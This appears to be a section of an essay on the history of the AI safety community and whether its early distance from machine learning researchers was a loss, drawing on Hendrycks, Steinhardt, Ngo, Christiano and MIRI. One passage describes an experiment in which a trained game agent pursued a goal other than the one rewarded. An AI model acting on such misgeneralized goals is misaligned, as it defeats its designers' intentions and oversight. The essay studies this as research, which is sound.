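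Mathematical results can stay useful after the programs they were first applied to are no longer used. The theorem about extra rewards holds for deep networks as well as for tables of numbers, and CHAI's best-known early idea built on inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers can also carry their knowledge and interests into later work. Someone who had spent ten years on the side effects of planning programs would have known in 2016 why the obvious penalties fail, and could have supervised students who knew more about neural networks. Weld stayed interested in side effects for two decades with hardly any encouragement. Russell went from a theorem about rewards to running a research centre, and Horvitz started a programme meant to last a century, which grew out of a weekend meeting at Asilomar.

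But an early interest in safe machines did not always grow into concern about advanced AI. Etzioni, who worked on the call to arms, and Ng, who worked on inverse reinforcement learning, both sat on the AAAI panel, yet both became well-known sceptics. An estimate that counts every early recruit as a permanent gain is therefore too high, even if all of their methods had survived.

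## Insiders' later judgements on whether the distance was a loss

Between 2022 and 2026, several people who had worked on AI safety for years looked back on how the early community had dealt with machine learning. Some regretted the distance, and others regretted how the field had closed it. Most accepted that some researchers had stayed away because of the community's manner or the problems it worked on. They disagreed much more about whether that was bad, which depends on what those researchers would have worked on.

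### Were researchers kept away?

In the list of safety problems that Dan Hendrycks published with Nicholas Carlini, Steinhardt and others in 2021, he left out the term "AGI" and only hinted at existential risk. He told the Alignment Newsletter that he would have enjoyed discussing that risk at length, but that research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) covered many of the same problems for readers who already worried about existential risk. They explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

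Hendrycks had published widely at machine learning conferences and knew his readers, though he did not test his guess by showing them both versions. If he was right, the critics' case is weaker, because he had the right training and style and still thought he had to leave the main worry out. This suggests that the subject itself put researchers off, in which case the early community could have kept these readers only by talking about something else.

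Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, which the readers in Gates and Burns's study liked, is also a judgement on the two communities. He contrasted an engineering approach, in which people start from the failures of existing systems and ask which will get worse, with a philosophical one, in which they start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments such as the paperclip maker. He had begun closer to the engineers, and in 2014 he had urged MIRI to write for computer scientists. He put the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophers at about zero. By 2022 he thought that researchers significantly underrated the philosophical approach, and that the philosophers still underrated data.

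*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the community's big mistakes, respondents commonly cited relying on overly theoretical arguments, being too insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. These are the critics' complaints, made by people who had joined anyway. But respondents also blamed the community for supporting the leading AGI companies and so encouraging a race between them, which is a complaint about too little distance.

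The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because he could easily reach them. All of them were at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, and many criticised MIRI. He approached some of MIRI's staff, but none was available, so nobody from MIRI answered the criticisms.

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics outside the community dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". But LessWrong can't have been the only source of such attitudes, because AGI also seemed odd to people at a company that was trying to build it. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that most of the researchers he met there considered its AGI mission an eccentricity.

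One former research associate of the Singularity Institute, who worked at Google at the time, has described leaving for a different reason. The associate had joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, but found less of it than expected and many emails about saving the world. The emails became overwhelming, and the associate left later that year. This technically trained recruit wanted more of the formal work that critics say kept such people away.

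### What more researchers would have added

If the community did lose recruits, the size of the loss depends on how valuable their work would have been. Hendrycks and Woodside thought machine learning researchers could contribute through good benchmarks, which would make small improvements visible and could draw in a large research community.

They also saw a danger in safety research that makes AI systems more capable in general, a side effect they called a "capabilities externality". They wanted researchers to choose problems where they could improve safety without improving general ability much. A method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests passes this test if the model is no better at anything else afterwards. Training a chatbot to be more helpful is a doubtful case, because it makes the product better as well as more obedient.

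In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented his own field to an audience of alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale" of what theirs might look like in ten years. Researchers in his field had data sets, scores and prestigious conferences, and have written thousands of papers on inputs that fool neural networks. Yet attackers broke most of the proposed defences soon after publication. So bringing many machine learning researchers into safety in 2010 would not have guaranteed progress either.

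Some insiders think the early community's way of publishing was better than the academic one. In a comment on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post in favour of writing for academics, a former neuroscientist argues that other sciences should copy the forum. He says that experts discuss a journal article in private and after a long wait, but criticise a forum post in public within days. His point about speed is fair, but it assumes that the experts are on the forum.

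### Ngo's argument that closing the distance did harm

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism. He argues that alignment researchers gave up clear thinking to win approval from machine learning researchers, investors and funders, and then helped speed up the technology they feared. Ngo moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and now works on agent foundations, which he had dismissed during his first five years in the field. He acknowledges that readers could see him as promoting his own subject.

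Richard Ngo thinks the early community's strength was that its members could take a simple idea seriously and build further ideas on it. One such idea was that a trained system may acquire goals different from the objective its designers trained it on. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he names early LessWrong and FHI as places that encouraged unusual thinking.

In his view, machine learning had less room for such ideas because researchers had to divide their work into papers and defend each one with a proof or an experiment. Until recently, for example, reinforcement learning theorists mostly studied problems small enough to list every situation in a table, because proofs were easier for these. They learned much less about the larger problems that arise in practice. A community that adopts these standards to attract recruits may stop working on questions that are still too vague for a paper.

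Ngo set aside the third part of the sequence, "Conforming to the ML Community", for the attempts to recruit mainstream researchers and their downsides. He had already given his own work as an example in February, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo 2026), which discusses why the two communities' ontologies, or basic concepts, did not match. His paper "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" was mainly meant to express alignment concepts in machine learning's terms. He now values that much less, and he regards the pressure from Open Philanthropy and other groups to do such work as "a significant mistake". He still thinks that some contact would have been valuable, because machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers improve their work.

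A leading machine learning conference accepted the paper, so it was a success by the critics' standard. Ngo can reasonably say that he would rather have spent the time on something else, but nobody knows what he would have discovered. And at least one of the community's best concepts kept its meaning when put into machine learning terms. In 2022 Krueger and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, because it had learned a goal other than the one they rewarded. This is the idea Ngo admires, demonstrated in a way that any student could reproduce.

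### Prestige and money

Much of Ngo's evidence about prestige concerns funders and technology entrepreneurs rather than machine learning researchers. He says Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and for years gave heavy weight to its lack of impressive endorsements. Karnofsky became convinced after eminent people received *Superintelligence* well. But he then gave most of the money to eminent institutions, not to the people who had been right early.

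In 2017, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding went to MIRI. Almost $10 million went to university groups, and most of the rest to OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, who had moved to the foundation from FHI, wrote that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers and so would not attract many new people to the field. Ngo objects that the foundation was relying on the taste of researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously. The objection is reasonable, since the grants were meant to address that indifference. But Dewey's forecast about recruitment may still have been correct, and Ngo offers no evidence against it.

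The OpenAI grant also mattered more than the foundation could have expected. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the $30 million grant would have been 3% of the total. TechCrunch later reported that donors gave only about $133 million, and the grant was more than a fifth of that.

Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction, which had no prestige, was much better than outreach to Silicon Valley's elite at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment. The fiction did bring readers to LessWrong, but Ngo doesn't say how many researchers it produced. Even if he is right, it may not have done better than a good paper at a machine learning conference, since he compares it with elite outreach.

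### What alignment researchers did for language models

Ngo's most detailed case concerns OpenAI. Amodei led the scaling of its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, arguing in part that safety researchers needed a model capable enough to discuss human values with. Christiano and others applied their method of training on human preferences to such models. John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked on WebGPT, which could look things up online, and defended it as alignment research because it might make models more honest. A member of the team told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web".

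Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on human preferences, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. But that version of GPT-3 had been trained neither on preferences nor to imitate good answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from Christiano's method and how much from imitation. OpenAI also found that people preferred models trained on preferences to models of the same size trained only to imitate. The method therefore improved the product, but the experiment did not measure how many users or investors ChatGPT would have lost without it.

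Safety researchers also had an argument for speeding up AI progress. If they held back, unused computing power and easy discoveries would accumulate until someone exploited them all at once, so faster progress now would mean slower and safer progress later. Ngo answers that progress usually builds on earlier progress. The argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits how fast AI can improve, and safety researchers found reasons to work on removing one limit after another.

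This is serious evidence that alignment researchers helped to advance AI, but weaker evidence against recruiting machine learning researchers, because any harm came largely from people the early community had already reached. Christiano had come through LessWrong, and Amodei had known MIRI's arguments since at least 2013. Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He claims more firmly that people who produce the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with power.

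*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the sequence, describes Ngo as writing about strategic errors that were potentially fatal but can still be fixed. Other readers doubted that these were errors. One suggested that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it, so any available strategy would lead to a poor outcome, including the early community's original one. Another argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than another company would have done in its place.

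### Was the older approach worth protecting?

The computer scientist Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong's decision theory, disputed Ngo's view that the early community was a model of clarity. He pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher, and argued that more money in 2016 would have funded that plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan by then. Dai cited its statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards an AI with a more limited task.

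Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". It began with mathematics, so a failure at the first step would leave only some unused theorems, whereas a laboratory that fails to make its models safe still has the models. That is a real advantage, but the plan had it only because it did not succeed; if the mathematics had worked, a small group would have gone on to build the most dangerous machine it could imagine.

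Others doubted that agent foundations could have produced much. One commenter, whom MIRI's paper on cooperation between programs credits for its main result, called the subject extremely enjoyable mathematics with little connection to aligning present AI. Another thought that intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. The comparison shows that such a theory is possible, but many subjects have gone a long time without one.

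They also argued about whether theory could have come first. One reader noted that engineers built steam engines before physicists had a science of heat, so safety researchers may have needed working AI systems to study. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. If theory and engineering advance together, the early community lost something by staying away from the engineers, even if it was right to value theory.

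The forecasts count in the critics' favour. Christiano argued that people might build AGI with existing methods, without any deep new understanding of intelligence, and Ngo accepts that events have so far supported him. In 2013 Muehlhauser expected something similar, though MIRI did not want to build AGI that way. Ngo still disagrees with Christiano's research strategy. He thinks researchers could still use a theory of agents to make neural networks safe, and that Christiano's approach wrongly ruled this out.

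### What MIRI's staff have said

MIRI's leaders have mostly defended their choice of problems. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, said MIRI looked for problems it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. In a 2018 dialogue about aiming rockets, the character standing in for Yudkowsky repeatedly warned against looking for direct links between such research and its applications. Both men were explaining why the work had no obvious use yet, one of the things machine learning researchers most disliked about it.

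Yudkowsky has also doubted that recruits from other fields would help. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he wrote that a funder could not pay famous geniuses millions of dollars each and expect great alignment work, because the geniuses would not know where the real difficulties lay and the funder could not tell good work from bad. He had said much the same about newcomers in 2013, and MIRI's workshops had given him some reason to think so. But nobody had tried this. The closest comparison is the large safety teams at the AI companies. Whether they succeeded depends on whether their work counts as alignment research, and Yudkowsky thinks most of it does not.

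He does think the field lost an opportunity, though a different one from the one the critics describe. He has called it "a huge, huge mistake" that funders did not spend more on alignment while the field was small, weird and unproven, and he believes no later sum could make up for it. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, because it no longer expected alignment research of any kind to succeed in time.
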